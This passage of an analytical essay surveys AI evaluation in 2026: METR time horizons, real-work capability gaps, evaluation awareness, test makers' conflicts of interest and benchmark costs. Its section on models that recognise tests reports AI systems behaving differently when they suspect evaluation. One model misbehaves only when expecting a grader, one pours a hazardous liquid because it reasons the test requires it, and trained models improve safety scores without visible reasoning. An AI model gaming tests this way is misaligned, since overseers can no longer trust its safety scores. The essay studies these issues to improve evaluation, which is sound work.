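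The long tasks also have the least human data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest rely on estimates. With so few measurements for long tasks, small choices in the analysis matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a corrected mistake that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

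The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours could be 7 or 37. Doublings also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

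METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models are improving at test design as well. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

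Measurements from real work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon is therefore roughly two to four hours, whereas the best models had already reached METR's limit of 16 hours by May. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds an even larger gap at 80% success. It puts the horizon there at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes in Google's, and calculates that extrapolations from test scores are 33 to 41 times as long.

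Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. Its human testers are new to each project, so they need longer than an employee who knows the code. Its tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week. Naam's multiples are rough because they rest on several conversions between scales and on his own adjustments for ambiguous tasks. But the direction of the gap is clear, and a 16-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over two days of ordinary work.

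### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If it recognises the test and behaves better, its safety score will overstate how safe it is in use. A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, as Hacker Opus did when it misbehaved only if it expected a grader.

*SayDo* is a test in which models control a robot in a simulation, sometimes with dangerous instructions. *SayDo* (2026) reports that, in dangerous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they appeared to suspect they were being tested in 19% of episodes with a single instruction and response, and in 6% of episodes where they acted, saw the result and acted again. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others.

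If suspicion caused the difference, and the model was suspicious in a fifth of its test episodes but never in real use, the test would show a rate of 36% instead of 39%. This error is small but would grow as models got better at spotting tests. Suspicion may not be the cause, though, because a scene with an obvious hazard may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model wrote that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

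*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers varied whether a model reasoned about being tested. They found that this reasoning reduced the model's hidden misbehaviour. In another study, models trained on documents describing how tests work got better safety scores without mentioning a test, so reading their reasoning would not reveal the problem.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models mention being tested more often. The same paper summarises work by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who examined OLMo-3, an openly released model, after each stage of its training. After pre-training, the model almost never mentioned being tested. Mentions became much more common after it learned from worked examples, fell after training on preferences, and rose again after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Aranguri and Bloom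 found that extending only this last stage roughly doubled the mentions.

This counts what models write, and reinforcement learning tends to make their reasoning longer, which gives them more chances to mention a test. It also doesn't isolate the effect of practice in simulated applications. To isolate it, a developer could train one copy of a model on mathematics problems and another in simulated office software, then test which was better at telling a simulated office from a real one.

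The UK's AI Security Institute has a way to make such comparisons. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), its researchers took tasks that their own staff had given Claude Code, a programming agent, and recreated them inside the test software. They could then ask a model which records came from real use. If the model can identify a recreated task, it is detecting the test software, but if it identifies only the sabotage scenarios, it is detecting something unusual in the request. This may be unavoidable, because it would be odd for anyone to put a model in charge of something so dangerous.

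### Test makers with something to sell

Like Surge and Mercor, Scale AI makes tests and also sells training tasks. Its *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today* advertises a product for "hillclimbing Scale's RLI", meaning raising a model's score on Scale's test of freelance work. The training tasks cover six of the test's fields, including animation, video production and game development. Scale says it keeps its products separate from its test sets.

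Even so, a model could learn what this company's experts reward, or improve much more at these six kinds of freelance work than at translation or bookkeeping. The score could then be a poor guide to freelance work in general, even if the gain is real. Buyers should therefore ask which of the test maker's tasks a model was trained on, and test makers should publish a list of the laboratories that bought their training tasks.

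Other measurements depend on the companies under examination. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used its access to the company to judge how much AI is speeding up research there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers can't judge which is right without seeing it. Academic researchers can also have ties to the companies they evaluate. Three of Marro's co-authors work for Microsoft, which made one of the eight models in their ranking.

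### The benchmark ceiling

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that scarce human judgement will increasingly limit what anyone can measure. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems. If those systems all answer the same 90 of 100 questions correctly, only the other 10 can distinguish between them. As AI systems improve, fewer experts can write questions at that level, so each replacement question costs more than the last.

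They also expect companies to spend too little on good tests, because a test's maker receives only part of its value to the laboratories, customers and regulators that rely on it. They recommend public or quasi-public funding, independent governance and a secret pool of questions that the maintainers keep renewing. The procedures for writing and scoring the questions would be public.

The argument for public funding is convincing. The argument about cost is weaker, because Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise faster and faster as difficulty increases, then derive the problem from that assumption. Their evidence that expert judgement is scarce comes from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour and benefits if clients believe such judgement is scarce.

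Their model also assumes that a question's difficulty depends on the quality of the expert who writes it. This is true of an exam like GPQA but not of the IKEA pieces, which needed no rare expertise. An open problem is hard because nobody has solved it, and an optimisation task gets harder as the record improves. In the critique method, models write the questions and people need only check specific claims.

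These replies don't make testing cheap. Suppose an organisation wants to know how long people take to do 100 tasks, each a month of work (160 hours), and has two people do each one. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, this would cost about $3.6 million before the organisation tested any models. Models also can't design the tests yet, if METR's staff are right that none of the tests models proposed were useful.
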